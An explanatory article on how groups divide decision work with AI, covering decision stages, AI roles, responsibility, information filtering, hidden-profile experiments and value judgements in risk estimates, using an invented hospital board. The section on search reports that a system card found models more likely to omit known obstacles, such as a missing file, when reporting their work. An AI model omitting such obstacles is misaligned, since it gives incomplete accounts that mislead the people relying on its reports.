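# Division of labour between humans and AI in collective decisions: who gathers information, who decides and who is responsible

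## The stages of a collective decision and the kinds of responsibility

A collective decision is a choice that several people make under a shared procedure and that binds the group or those it acts for. Company boards, parliamentary committees, town councils and panels of judges make such decisions, and they have long relied on clerks to collect the papers and experts to estimate the consequences. Many now give some of the work to artificial intelligence (AI), including large language models, which read and write ordinary text, and statistical models, which predict outcomes from past data. The division of labour between people and AI covers who does which part of the work, who has the power to choose, and who must justify the choice afterwards.

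Justification matters because collective decisions usually leave some people worse off, or at least outvoted. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) defines collective decision-making as a process in which groups form preferences, exchange information and settle on outcomes whose legitimacy depends on acceptance even by those who wanted something else.

### A hospital board

In an invented example, the board of a district hospital must decide whether to close the hospital's small maternity unit, which delivers about 300 babies a year. The unit does not have specialists on duty all night, but a larger hospital 50 minutes away by road does. The board's five members are a chair, an obstetrician, a nurse, an accountant and a representative of the town, and three votes are enough to decide.

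Before the board votes, someone has to count recent births and work out how long the drive to hospital takes from each village in both winter and summer. Someone also has to estimate the risk that a birth in the small unit goes wrong because there is no specialist, and the opposing risk that a woman in labour does not reach the larger hospital in time. The board has to hear the residents. Its members then weigh safety against access, which the data alone cannot settle, and vote. Afterwards, someone has to explain the result at the town hall, while staff move midwives and redraw ambulance routes.

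### Four stages, each with its own degree of automation

The usual way to divide a decision into stages comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four classes of function that a designer can automate: information acquisition (gathering information), information analysis, decision and action selection (choosing), and action implementation (carrying out the choice). Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can automate each to a different degree.

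For the hospital, the question "how automated is the decision?" has four answers, one for each stage. An AI might gather nearly all the information, reading ten years of birth records and calculating every route without help. In the analysis, it might propose a risk estimate that the obstetrician then checks line by line. The choice could stay fully manual, decided by five raised hands. It would be more automated if the AI ranked the options, and more still if the AI's recommendation took effect unless three members objected. Carrying out the decision might be shared, with the AI drafting letters to expectant mothers and a clerk reading each one before it goes out.

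Two items on the board's list fit the scheme badly. Weighing safety against access falls between analysis and choice. Explaining the result belongs to no stage, because it means giving people reasons after the choice is made.

Parasuraman and colleagues judge how far to automate each stage primarily by the effect on the performance of the people who remain, and secondarily by reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. They put human performance first because they hold that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, a board member who reads a one-page summary instead of two hundred letters from residents saves time, but also arrives at the vote knowing different things. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) still takes their model as a starting point for dividing work between researchers and AI.

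### Four ways to share the work

Besides knowing the stage at which an AI works, the board needs to know how to combine the AI's work with that of the members. Puranam, a scholar of organisation design, proposed a typology for this in 2021 and restated it in Quality Digest. In this typology, people and AI either specialise in different tasks or do the same task. They work either in sequence, where one party's output becomes the other's input, or in parallel, where both outputs go directly into the final decision. These two distinctions give four forms, and the hospital board could use any of them.

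| | In sequence | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks | The AI calculates travel times and risks; the members then vote with the figures in front of them. | The AI estimates the medical risks while the members interview residents; the board combines the two. |
| Same task | The AI studies the whole file and drafts a recommendation; the members study the same file and confirm or replace it. | The members and the AI separately forecast whether births will fall below 250 a year; the chair compares the forecasts. |

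Specialisation makes sense when one party is clearly better at part of the job. Puranam's examples are leading a meeting, which suits people, and comparing the financial performance of many companies, which suits an algorithm. Two judges who make different mistakes can correct each other, which can justify having both do the same task despite the duplicated effort.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, tested one such arrangement. A person and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. On six existing datasets covering skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection, geopolitical forecasting and criminal rearrest, this was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. The gain depends on how much the errors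 of people and the AI differ. In the simulations, the arrangement could no longer beat both the AI alone and the human majority once people and the AI judged almost every case alike.

All of these tasks, and the forecast of births, have a right answer that someone can eventually look up. Whether a safer delivery is worth a 50-minute drive is a different kind of question. The AI and the obstetrician can disagree about it without either being wrong, so there may be no error for the other's judgment to cancel. The accuracy results therefore apply to parts of the board's work but provide little evidence about its vote as a whole.

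Puranam's four forms all assume that both humans and AI contribute. *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh, describes similar arrangements, in which human and AI decisions follow one another in either order or are combined into a joint result. It adds full delegation, in which people hand the decision over to AI entirely.

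### The positions an AI can hold

A group also has to decide how much authority to give the AI's output. Most cases fit one of five levels, ranging from an AI that only supplies facts to one that has complete power over the choice.

A tool, such as the route calculator that produces the 50 minutes, performs a task that a member sets, without recommending an option.

An adviser recommends, warns or objects, and the members may ignore it. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 papers using categories from the psychology of teams, which distinguish advising by the adviser's lack of authority over the person advised. Berger and colleagues describe advising as the dominant way of combining people and AI. Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, reviewed 113 papers on language models in decision-making and found 17 recurring roles, including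 several kinds of advising, such as giving a second opinion, arguing against the current favourite and supplying alternative perspectives.

A mediator helps members communicate with each other. It might summarise where the nurse and the accountant differ and draft a motion that both could sign. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024. It writes statements meant to capture a group's common ground, and according to *Habermolt* (2026), participants in a large British study preferred them to those of human mediators. Researchers often make finer distinctions, as Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) do in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, which separates mediation from moderation (enforcing the rules of discussion), facilitation (keeping it moving and drawing in quiet members) and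 debating. An AI that debates offers its own opinions or asks questions that challenge an emerging consensus, so it belongs with the advisers.

An AI is a voting member if its output counts as a vote. This is rare, but Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced a board member of this kind in *First in the Region* (2025).

A model is the sole decider when its output takes effect without humans voting on it. The hospital board would make a model the sole decider if it resolved in advance to close the unit whenever the unit's safety score from the model dropped below 70. The members would have voted on the rule but not on the closure itself.

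One system can hold more than one of these positions in a single evening, and its name is a poor guide to which. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* observes that labels such as "planner" or "critic" describe a function and may leave decision rights unspecified, so a critic may be able to find a fault but have no power to stop the work. A label can also understate a system's role. The "consensus generators" in the review by Chappidi and colleagues include an emergency-department system in which an agent titled doctor in charge combines the earlier analyses and formulates definitive care decisions. A board needs to know what happens if its members do nothing after the AI has produced its output.

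### Five things "responsible" can mean

Suppose the board closes the unit and, the next winter, a baby dies in an ambulance on the way to the larger hospital. People will ask who is responsible, and they may mean different things by it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, draw four senses of responsibility from philosophy and law: role, causal, moral and legal. Collective decisions need a fifth, answerability, because the person who explains a decision is often not the one who shaped it.

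Role responsibility means the duties that come with an office. The obstetrician has a duty to read the safety report before voting, whichever way the vote then goes.

Causal responsibility is how much a participant's contribution changed the outcome. If the AI left winter road closures out of its travel times, and one member of a three-to-two majority would otherwise have voted to keep the unit, the omission changed the result.

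Answerability is the duty to give reasons to everyone whose interests the decision affects, whether or not they took part in it. The chair must explain to the baby's parents why the board closed the unit, even if the chair voted against closure.

Moral blame is what someone deserves for acting wrongly without an adequate excuse. The accountant would deserve it if they had seen the error in the travel times and kept quiet because closure saved money.

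Liability means that a person or organisation can be legally penalised or made to pay compensation. A court might order the hospital to compensate the parents because the hospital failed to arrange the ambulance cover that the law required, even if no single member behaved badly.

When a machine does part of the work, a person can more easily have one kind of responsibility without the others. Douer and Meyer describe three ways in which a person's role can exceed their causal contribution. The person may have a duty but lack the authority to act on it. They may have the authority but be unable to use it sensibly because the system is opaque. Or they may be free to override the system at any time but still hardly change the likely outcomes, because of how the system and its surroundings behave. Douer and Meyer note that the law may still treat the person as fully responsible in each case.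 The opposite worry is a responsibility gap, where no one can properly bear responsibility for an outcome.

Many people also associate a participant's position in a group with responsibility. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) describes student project teams that tried out an AI in their discussions. One participant argued that the AI should not count as a team member because it cannot take responsibility for what it says. In that student's view, a member must be responsible for the team's decision, while a consultant need not be. This is one student's opinion, but it explains well enough why an AI adviser troubles people less than an AI with a vote.

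### AI informs, people decide and answer

The common default follows the same intuition. The AI gathers and analyses information, or at most advises, while people make the decision and are responsible for it. *Analytic Abduction* (2026), which proposes a procedure for strategic decisions, justifies this by saying that authorising a commitment has "consequences that humans must own". Hospital boards had consultants gather information for them long before they used software to do it. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that researchers who study organisations have long accepted that one unit can gather information while another decides.

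The default works only if the stages can be cleanly separated, and there is reason to doubt that they can. *Impacts of machine learning on work revision* applies the four-stage model to machine learning but treats analysis and choice together, because together they match an action to a set of inputs. The hospital case has the same problem. If the AI's risk analysis concludes that a unit is "unsafe", somebody has already chosen the level of risk that counts as unsafe, which involves weighing safety against access. Part of the board's decision would then have been made before it voted.

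It must also be true that final say brings control. Final say is the formal power to adopt or reject an option, and the five members have it. Real authority is effective control over which option the group adopts, whoever has the final say. The economists Aghion and Tirole drew this distinction in 1997, and *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) uses it to ask whether workers with AI support actually control the decisions assigned to them.

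For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. A radiologist said that doctors still made the final call, with the AI in the background. A recruiting director also had the formal power to disagree with the system, but its recommendation had become the starting point, and anyone who wanted to depart from it had to justify that to the team. Bank staff had lost even that formal power. The system approved or refused loans, and employees had to explain refusals to customers without knowing the reasons.

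Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each arrangement is, and none of the interviewees sat on a board. Five board members with equal votes might resist a recommendation more readily than a lone employee, but each might also assume that another member had checked it.

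## How AI gathers and selects the information a group sees

A five-member board deciding the future of a maternity unit cannot read everything relevant to the decision. Someone has to search for material, filter out what is irrelevant, rank the rest and summarise it so that a board member can read it in an evening. An AI can now do all four steps, often in response to a single request. Each step uses only what the previous one kept, so a fact lost early rarely reappears, and the finished summary seldom shows that anything is missing.

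### Search

The wording of a search excludes some relevant material. If the hospital's managers ask an AI for evidence on the safety of small maternity units, it will probably return studies that compare births with and without specialists on duty. It may return little about births in ambulances, because researchers who study emergency transport use different terms. Other material can't be found with any wording. For example, if the ambulance crews record their winter delays in a paper logbook, a search of the hospital's files won't find them.

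Researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems decide what to investigate next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight research problems in AI development. The model under test described experiments in words. A second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran the experiments and reported the results, so the comparison did not depend on programming ability. At least two of 24 human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the standard. The study measured efficiency by computing time, so a model that needed 10 hours to reach a score that took the expert 20 hours would be twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and an average run cost about a thirtieth as much. The leading models' efficiency on this measure has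 doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This is a good reason to let an AI choose the follow-up checks once the board has set the question, but a weaker reason to let it set the question. Jaffe and Sherburn count the choice of problem as part of research taste, but they supplied the problems themselves and designed tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results. The hospital board, by contrast, gets one experiment, and if it closes the unit, it may need years to learn whether births became safer.

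*rTaste* (2026) bears more directly on how AI chooses what to investigate. In it, models read a recent paper and proposed small experiments inspired by it. Most of the proposals were sound, but most either tested the paper itself or extended it in a way that many researchers would have suggested, and few opened a new direction. If the same holds outside research, an AI asked what the board should investigate would sensibly suggest birth numbers, travel times and staffing costs, but it might not suggest finding out whether the larger hospital could lend the small one a specialist at night.

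A search can also fail without the reader finding out. In November 2026, OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, with a safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays the report's finding that both models performed about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a missing file as an example of such an obstacle and says that extra instructions in the company's coding agent substantially reduce the omissions.

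In the hospital's case, the missing file might hold January's ambulance times. If the AI could not open it and averaged the other eleven months without mentioning the gap, the board would get a travel time that was correct for the data used but too short for winter. The board can ask the AI to list every source it tried and failed to open. This takes little effort, but an AI that left the missing file out of its answer could also omit it from the list, so someone should compare the list with the log of files the software opened.

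### Filtering and ranking

A filter removes items that fail a rule. A ranking only puts them in order, so whether anything is lost depends on how far down the list people read. If an AI ranks 200 letters from residents, group members who read them all still see every letter, but those who read only the top 20 miss the other 180.

Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, traced this effect in hiring. They examined a commercial AI recruitment tool that a municipality was considering, before it was put into use. Using documents from the vendor and the municipality and more than ten hours of interviews, they mapped which information reaches whom.

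In the municipality's existing process for senior posts, a recruiter and the hiring manager each score every CV on a four-grade scale. They then meet to agree on a shortlist, and personality tests, interviews and reference checks follow. The AI tool removes applicants who lack a mandatory qualification, interviews the others by chat, scores their answers and produces a ranked list. The CV does not affect the scores. The vendor and the municipality together write a template that sets the questions and the weight of each answer, so the scores may not reflect a strength that no question covers. The tool sends a minority of candidates to a human evaluator instead of scoring them automatically, and the list does not show which candidates these were.

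Brännström and colleagues then modelled three ways of using the same tool, from least to most automated. In the first, the AI receives the applications and applies the mandatory requirements, and people assess everyone who passes. In the second, the AI's scores replace those of the recruiter and the manager, but the selection meeting still considers all the candidates on the list. In the third, there is no selection meeting. Candidates who score above a threshold go on to tests and interviews, and no person looks at the others.

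The hiring manager makes the final choice in all three versions, but in the fullest one the manager can choose only from a pool that the AI has fixed. Testing the AI model alone could not reveal this difference, because all three versions use the same model.

The middle version looks most like a board meeting. The participants have not scored the candidates themselves, so they arrive without opinions. Accepting the ranking takes no effort, while overriding it means going through each candidate's detailed scores. Brännström and colleagues expect this to encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Nobody had yet used the tool, so their map shows where that pressure would arise but not how often people would give in to it.

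The hospital board could face the same pressure over its options. An AI might rank four of them: closure, a midwife-led unit, a shared rota with the larger hospital, and no change. The board papers might then describe only the top two in detail. Members could still vote for any option, but if the shared rota ranked third or fourth, a member who preferred it would have to work out the case for it alone.

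### Summarising

A summary has to leave things out, and the omissions are hard to notice because every remaining sentence can be true. For example, ten letters about ice on one particular hill in January might become "some residents raised concerns about access". A group member who reads that sentence learns that people are worried, but not that the problem is ice on that hill.

A board member who relies on a summary is in a position that the philosopher John Hardwig described in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig pointed out that people hold many beliefs without having the evidence themselves, only reasons to think that someone else has it. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, which drew on more specialised skills than any one of them had. He argued that such reliance can be rational, and sometimes more rational than thinking for oneself, as long as there are good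 reasons to trust the other party.

Boards already depend on people in this way. The accountant cannot judge the obstetrician's view of a difficult birth, but knows how she trained, has seen her admit mistakes and can ask her to explain. Members can gain similar grounds for trusting an AI by testing it on old files where they already know what mattered. They can also ask it to link each statement to its source, which lets them check the statement against the original letter but doesn't reveal letters the summary left out. An Australian court also considered directors' reliance on such summaries in a case about the casino company Star Entertainment.

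To catch omissions, somebody has to read some of the originals, but this takes less work than it sounds. Suppose 10 of the 200 letters mention the icy hill and the summary leaves it out. A member who reads 20 letters chosen at random has a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If all five members read separate sets of 20, the chance that at least one of them finds one is 99.9%. A fact that appears in only one letter is harder to catch, with a 10% chance for one member and 50% for all five together. Even when the sampling works, only one member may know the fact, and that member still has to bring it up.

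### Facts that only one member knows

Groups are bad at using facts that only one member knows. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus demonstrated this in 1985 with what researchers now call a hidden-profile task. Each member receives some facts that everyone has and some that no one else has. The experimenter distributes the facts so that each member's own set favours one option, while all the facts together favour another. The group can find the better option only by pooling what its members know, and it usually fails.

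In the hospital's case, all five members might have read that the small unit has no specialist at night, which favours closure. The nurse alone might know that half the midwives would resign if they had to move. The accountant might have heard that the larger hospital wants payment for extra beds, and the town's representative might know about the hill. None of these last three facts would change the vote by itself, but together they might.

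Groups discuss widely known facts more than facts only one member knows, partly because more people can bring them up. In a group of five, if each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any particular fact they know, a fact known to all five comes up 83% of the time, and a fact known to one comes up 30% of the time. People are also more likely to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, and some stay silent because speaking up is uncomfortable. *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026), a study of people who speak up through a proxy, used a hidden-profile task in which groups chose a university president. It noted that the task gives members a reason to disclose what they know but also makes doing so socially risky.

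An AI that runs the discussion might help groups share information. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 281 groups of five people. Each group had ten minutes in an online chat to choose one of three fictional cities for a sports event. With one point added for each favourable fact and one subtracted for each unfavourable fact, the best city scored 6 and its main rival 2. But each member's sheet held only some of the facts, and on every sheet the rival led with 3 points against 1 or 2. Groups had either no help, a written reminder to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as facilitator. The facilitators knew nothing about the cities and were there to make sure that everyone contributed and to keep track of the arguments.

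The AI got people to share more. Its groups mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help, and every member added something new in 61% of its groups, against 39% of those without help. It seems to have done this by calling on people directly, which it did in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators.

The AI facilitator did not improve the groups' decisions. Only 23% of the groups with an AI facilitator chose the best city, compared with 31% of those with no facilitator and 30% of those with a human one, and these differences could be due to chance. Alsobay and colleagues calculated what each group would have chosen by adding up the facts its members had mentioned. With the AI, 63% would have picked the best city, so many of those groups chose wrongly despite having enough information. Their choices were more closely related to what they had heard about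 the rival city, which was the early favourite, than to what they had heard about the best one.

The experiment used strangers, a fictional question and a model that is now well behind the best. Alsobay and colleagues also chose the number of groups to detect a difference in the facts shared, so they could have missed a modest effect on decisions. Still, the gap between 63% and 23% suggests that after a board collects private facts, it should compare the options again from the beginning, before anyone defends a first preference.

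A board might be better served by an AI that reads each member's notes before the meeting and lists the facts that appear in only one set. The experiment provides no evidence on this, because its facilitator knew nothing about the cities. Handing the whole discussion to several AI agents would be less promising. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) found that groups of language models also fail at hidden-profile tasks.

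### When everyone relies on the same summary

A shared summary solves part of the hidden-profile problem, because everyone now knows the same things. It also reduces what a majority vote can add. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out his jury theorem, which concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters make their mistakes independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty.

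Suppose the hospital's five members must judge whether births will fall below 250 a year, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.837

Suppose a five-member board decides by majority vote, and each member is independently right 70% of the time. The board is then right 83.7% of the time. If all five members instead follow an AI summary that points to the right answer 80% of the time, each member's accuracy rises by ten percentage points, but the board's accuracy falls to 80% because all five votes now repeat the same judgment. Following the summary makes the board more accurate only if the summary is right more than 83.7% of the time.

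Often only some members will follow the summary while the rest judge for themselves. The same method gives the board's accuracy in each case.

| Members who follow the summary | Board's accuracy if the summary is right 80% of the time | Board's accuracy if the summary is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| One | 86.3% | 89.0% |
| Two | 84.7% | 91.0% |
| Three or more | 80.0% | 90.0% |

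In both columns, the board does best when only a minority of members use the summary. Once three members follow it, the other two can no longer change the result. But each member would do better individually by following it, so the board probably has to assign particular people to do the independent reading. This mix helps for the same reason as in the experiments by Berger and colleagues, where a person and an AI helped each other most when they made different mistakes.

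These figures depend on the strong assumptions that members are equally competent, vote honestly and do not influence one another, and that each member either follows the summary completely or ignores it. They also depend on the AI's mistakes being unrelated to the members' own, which is unlikely if both rely on the same faulty birth records. Finally, there must be a correct answer, which exists for the number of births but perhaps not for whether the unit should close.

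The assumption that probably fails most often is that the members were independent before they used AI. Board members have always read the same papers, usually written by the managers whose proposals they are judging. If those papers mislead one member, they are likely to mislead the others. For many boards, then, the realistic comparison is between two shared sources, the papers and the AI, because their members never had the independence that the 83.7% figure assumes.

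### How boards use AI, and what management tells them

For now, company boards mostly use AI to summarise board papers and tidy up minutes, according to an executive quoted in *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) whose firm, IQ-EQ, administers around 30,000 board meetings a year. AI also helps directors challenge proposals. The executive says that one director she has known for years has begun to ask questions they would never have asked before. At a company that makes many acquisitions, a director asks the AI to argue against every deal, and one chief executive has it play an activist investor, a shareholder who buys in to press for change. In April 2026, Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in Britain's FTSE 100 index to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board's work, including agenda planning and analysis before meetings.

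Some of this evidence comes from companies that sell software to boards. The head of Diligent, which makes software for sharing board documents and running meetings, told Birchall about the chief executive and the director who use AI for dissent. Board Intelligence, which builds AI software for boards, surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs in 2026, and 49% of the directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should continue to make. A July 2026 survey by the accounting firm Deloitte suggests that formal rules are lagging behind. Nearly half of public companies had not yet formally enabled or standardised AI use in board activities, and most had no AI policy specifically for the board.

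In *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, Jørgensen (2026) cites both surveys and argues that AI could make boards less dependent on their managers. Directors are part-time and meet only periodically, and management has historically decided what information they receive. With AI, directors can do analysis that once required management's staff. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which gives him an interest in this conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible. Suppose the hospital's managers favour closure and write a 200-page paper that puts the safety figures first. The accountant could give an AI both the paper and the raw birth records and ask where they differ. The AI might find that the managers counted every precautionary transfer to the larger hospital as a safety failure. Before AI, a part-time member would have needed an outside consultant or several free weekends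 to discover that.

How much independence the board gains depends on what the AI can read. If it has only the documents that managers have uploaded, it can help members examine management's account but can't give them a second one. Records from the ambulance service or reports from a health inspector would provide that. Managers and members may also overlook the same things if managers draft the paper with the same model that members use to question it. Mark Freebairn, who heads the board practice at the recruitment firm Odgers, warned in Birchall's article that AI could become a new source of groupthink if directors rely too heavily on a tool that few of them understand.

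## Quantitative analysis and the value judgements inside it

Once a board has its information, it needs estimates, such as how likely the small maternity unit is to be unsafe and how many women would reach the larger hospital too late. An AI can produce these quickly, so a simple rule for this stage would be that the AI predicts what will happen and people judge what each outcome is worth. The rule works only if nobody has built a value judgement into the predictions before the board members see them.

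### Prediction and judgement

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, gave the rule a mathematical form. A decision-maker has to choose an action, x, without knowing the true state of the world, θ. A prediction, s, changes how likely each state seems, and a payoff function, u(x, θ), gives the value of each action in each state. The best action is the x with the highest expected payoff:

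∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s)

Here F(θ | s) is the probability distribution over states given the prediction. For each action, the decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products, then picks the action with the largest total. In the standard theory, u is known. Agrawal and colleagues instead assume that a person has to work it out, which takes time and effort, and they call this work judgement.

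One of their examples is a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. The choice is easy if the bank knows whether the payment is fraudulent. Otherwise, it also has to work out how bad it is to turn away an honest customer compared with paying a thief. In another example, software analysing a liver scan might report a 66.6% chance that a mass is benign, a 33.3% chance that it is malignant and a 0.1% chance that it is not real. Whether a one-in-three chance of cancer justifies an invasive examination depends on what a needless procedure and a missed cancer would each mean for the patient, which the scan does not show.

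A good case for dividing the work this way is that the AI gets the questions whose answers someone can eventually check, such as the number of births. The division also protects the board's authority. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that keeping moral and political values out of scientific findings leaves a democracy's goals to its legitimate institutions instead of a handful of experts. In the hospital, weighing safety against access is the job of the board's five members, not the company that built the AI. Better predictions need not make the members less important either. In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, prediction and judgement make each other more valuable, as long as judgement is not too difficult.

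The 2019 model assumes that only people can judge. Agrawal and colleagues defended this assumption on the grounds that an AI had no way to work out what people value, beyond simple experiments in closed environments. Their later paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), treats generative AI as supplying some judgement too. A language model will readily propose how many minutes of driving a safer birth is worth, so the argument for leaving that question to the board has to rest more on who is entitled to answer it than on who is able to.

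### How likely is likely enough

Suppose the board defines the unit as unsafe if the risk of serious harm from a birth there is at least twice the risk at the larger hospital, and the AI estimates a probability p that the unit is unsafe. The board can then make two mistakes. It can keep an unsafe unit open, which does harm C1, or close a safe one, which does harm C2. These harms include everything members care about, such as injuries, long journeys and lost jobs.

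| | The unit is unsafe (probability p) | The unit is safe (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it open | C1 | 0 |
| Close it | 0 | C2 |

Keeping the unit open has an expected cost of p × C1, and closing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C2. Closing is better when

p × C1 > (1 − p) × C2

which rearranges to

p > C2 / (C1 + C2)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability above which the board should close the unit. It depends only on how many times worse one mistake is than the other, so members have to judge that ratio but don't have to put a price on an injured baby.

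Suppose the AI estimates a 0.35 probability that the unit is unsafe. The obstetrician thinks keeping an unsafe unit open is four times as bad as closing a safe one, so her threshold for closing it is 0.2. For her, keeping the unit open has an expected loss of 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 and closing it 0.65 × 1 = 0.65, so she votes to close it. The town's representative thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, which gives a threshold of 0.5. Keeping the unit open now has an expected loss of 0.35 and closing it 0.65, so the representative votes to keep it open. Both accept the AI's estimate, and a more precise one would not make them agree unless it fell below 0.2 or rose above 0.5.

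The board can at least use the formula to work out what to argue about. At a probability of 0.35, the two options are equally good when C1 is 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9, times C2. The question for the board is therefore whether leaving an unsafe unit open is more or less than about twice as bad as closing a safe one.

If the AI had instead written that the unit is "probably safe", it would have been correct, since 0.35 is less than half. But a board that kept the unit open for that reason would have treated the two mistakes as equally bad without discussing whether they were.

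A cautious rule does not avoid the problem either. When nobody can justify a probability, one option is the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which is to choose the action whose worst result is least bad. In the table, the worst result of keeping the unit is C1 and the worst result of closing it is C2. A member who thinks C1 is larger would therefore close the unit, even if it is probably safe. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, the philosopher Jeffrey (1956) called this rule a counsel of extreme pessimism. He accepted that it might sometimes be wise but knew of no account of when it would be.

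The formula also compares only the actions that someone has entered. A night rota shared with the larger hospital might be better than both closure and no change, but the board would not discover that option by estimating p. In their 2025 paper, Agrawal and colleagues call the ability to spot such improvements opportunity judgement. They distinguish it from payoff judgement, the ability to choose the right action once the state is known. A board that asks an AI only for p gets no help with either kind of judgement.

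### The argument from inductive risk

So far, the AI has supplied a probability and the members have supplied the values. Many philosophers of science doubt that an analyst can supply only probabilities and leave the value judgements to others. Rudner gave the classic version of their argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. For ethical reasons, we should want much more evidence for the claim about the drug.

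Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas applied the idea to the choice of a significance level, the standard that a difference in the data must meet before researchers count it as real. Her examples are studies that test whether dioxins, a group of pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. A stricter standard produces fewer false positives (reports of an effect that does not exist) but more false negatives (failures to detect one that does). Only a better test, such as one with more animals, reduces both. False positives can lead to needless regulation and false negatives to more cancer, so choosing a standard involves weighing one against the other.

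The same trade-off would arise in the hospital's records. Suppose the larger hospital has 2 cases of serious harm per 1,000 births, and the AI examines the small unit's 3,000 births over ten years. The unit should have had about 6 cases if it is just as safe, or about 12 if it is twice as dangerous. The actual count will vary by chance, so the AI needs a rule for when to raise the alarm.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm if the unit is as safe as the larger hospital | Chance of missing the danger if the unit is twice as dangerous |
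|---|---|---|
| Raise the alarm at 11 or more cases | 4% | 35% |
| Raise the alarm at 9 or more cases | 15% | 16% |

Researchers often use a 5% limit on false alarms, and here only the first rule meets it. Douglas observes that this limit usually comes from a field's tradition or from the statistics software, without anyone arguing for it. If an AI applied the convention and reported "no significant difference" at 10 cases, the board might never learn that the analysis had more than a one-in-three chance of missing a doubled risk.

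Douglas gives values only an indirect role, which is to help decide how much evidence is enough. She holds that they play this role throughout a study, when researchers choose methods, classify data and interpret results. In her view values are not themselves evidence, so the residents' wish to keep the unit is no reason to think it is safe.

People who evaluate AI models face the same problem. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a scientific challenge in which models scored poorly at predicting how people's lives would turn out. Wrongly concluding that life outcomes are hard to predict may deprive governments of useful tools, while wrongly concluding that they are easy to predict may lead governments to waste money and harm the people they meant to help. Deciding what the scores show involves weighing the consequences of each mistake.

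Dressel (2022) reports that many specialists now reject the ideal of value-free science and counts inductive risk among the most prominent arguments against it. In *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) reply that this argument shows only that scientists can be wrong, which defenders of the ideal already accept. They point out that a significance test decides whether a pattern in the data counts as evidence, while scientists accept a theory only after several kinds of evidence support it. They add that disagreements about social values are harder to settle than disagreements about facts, so bringing values in would make consensus less likely.

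This is a reasonable defence of a science that can wait for more evidence, but a hospital board that has to vote in the spring may have only one analysis of one set of records. Uygun Tunç and Tunç themselves distinguish the evidence needed to accept a scientific claim from the evidence needed to act, and the board is deciding how to act.

### Reporting probabilities or hedged claims

Jeffrey replied to Rudner that if the trouble starts when analysts accept a hypothesis, perhaps they should not accept any. Suppose tests make it very likely that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate a monkey but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child. Whether a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. If the scientist gives both of them the probability instead, each can apply their own threshold.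 In the hospital's case, the AI would report 0.35 and leave out the word "safe".

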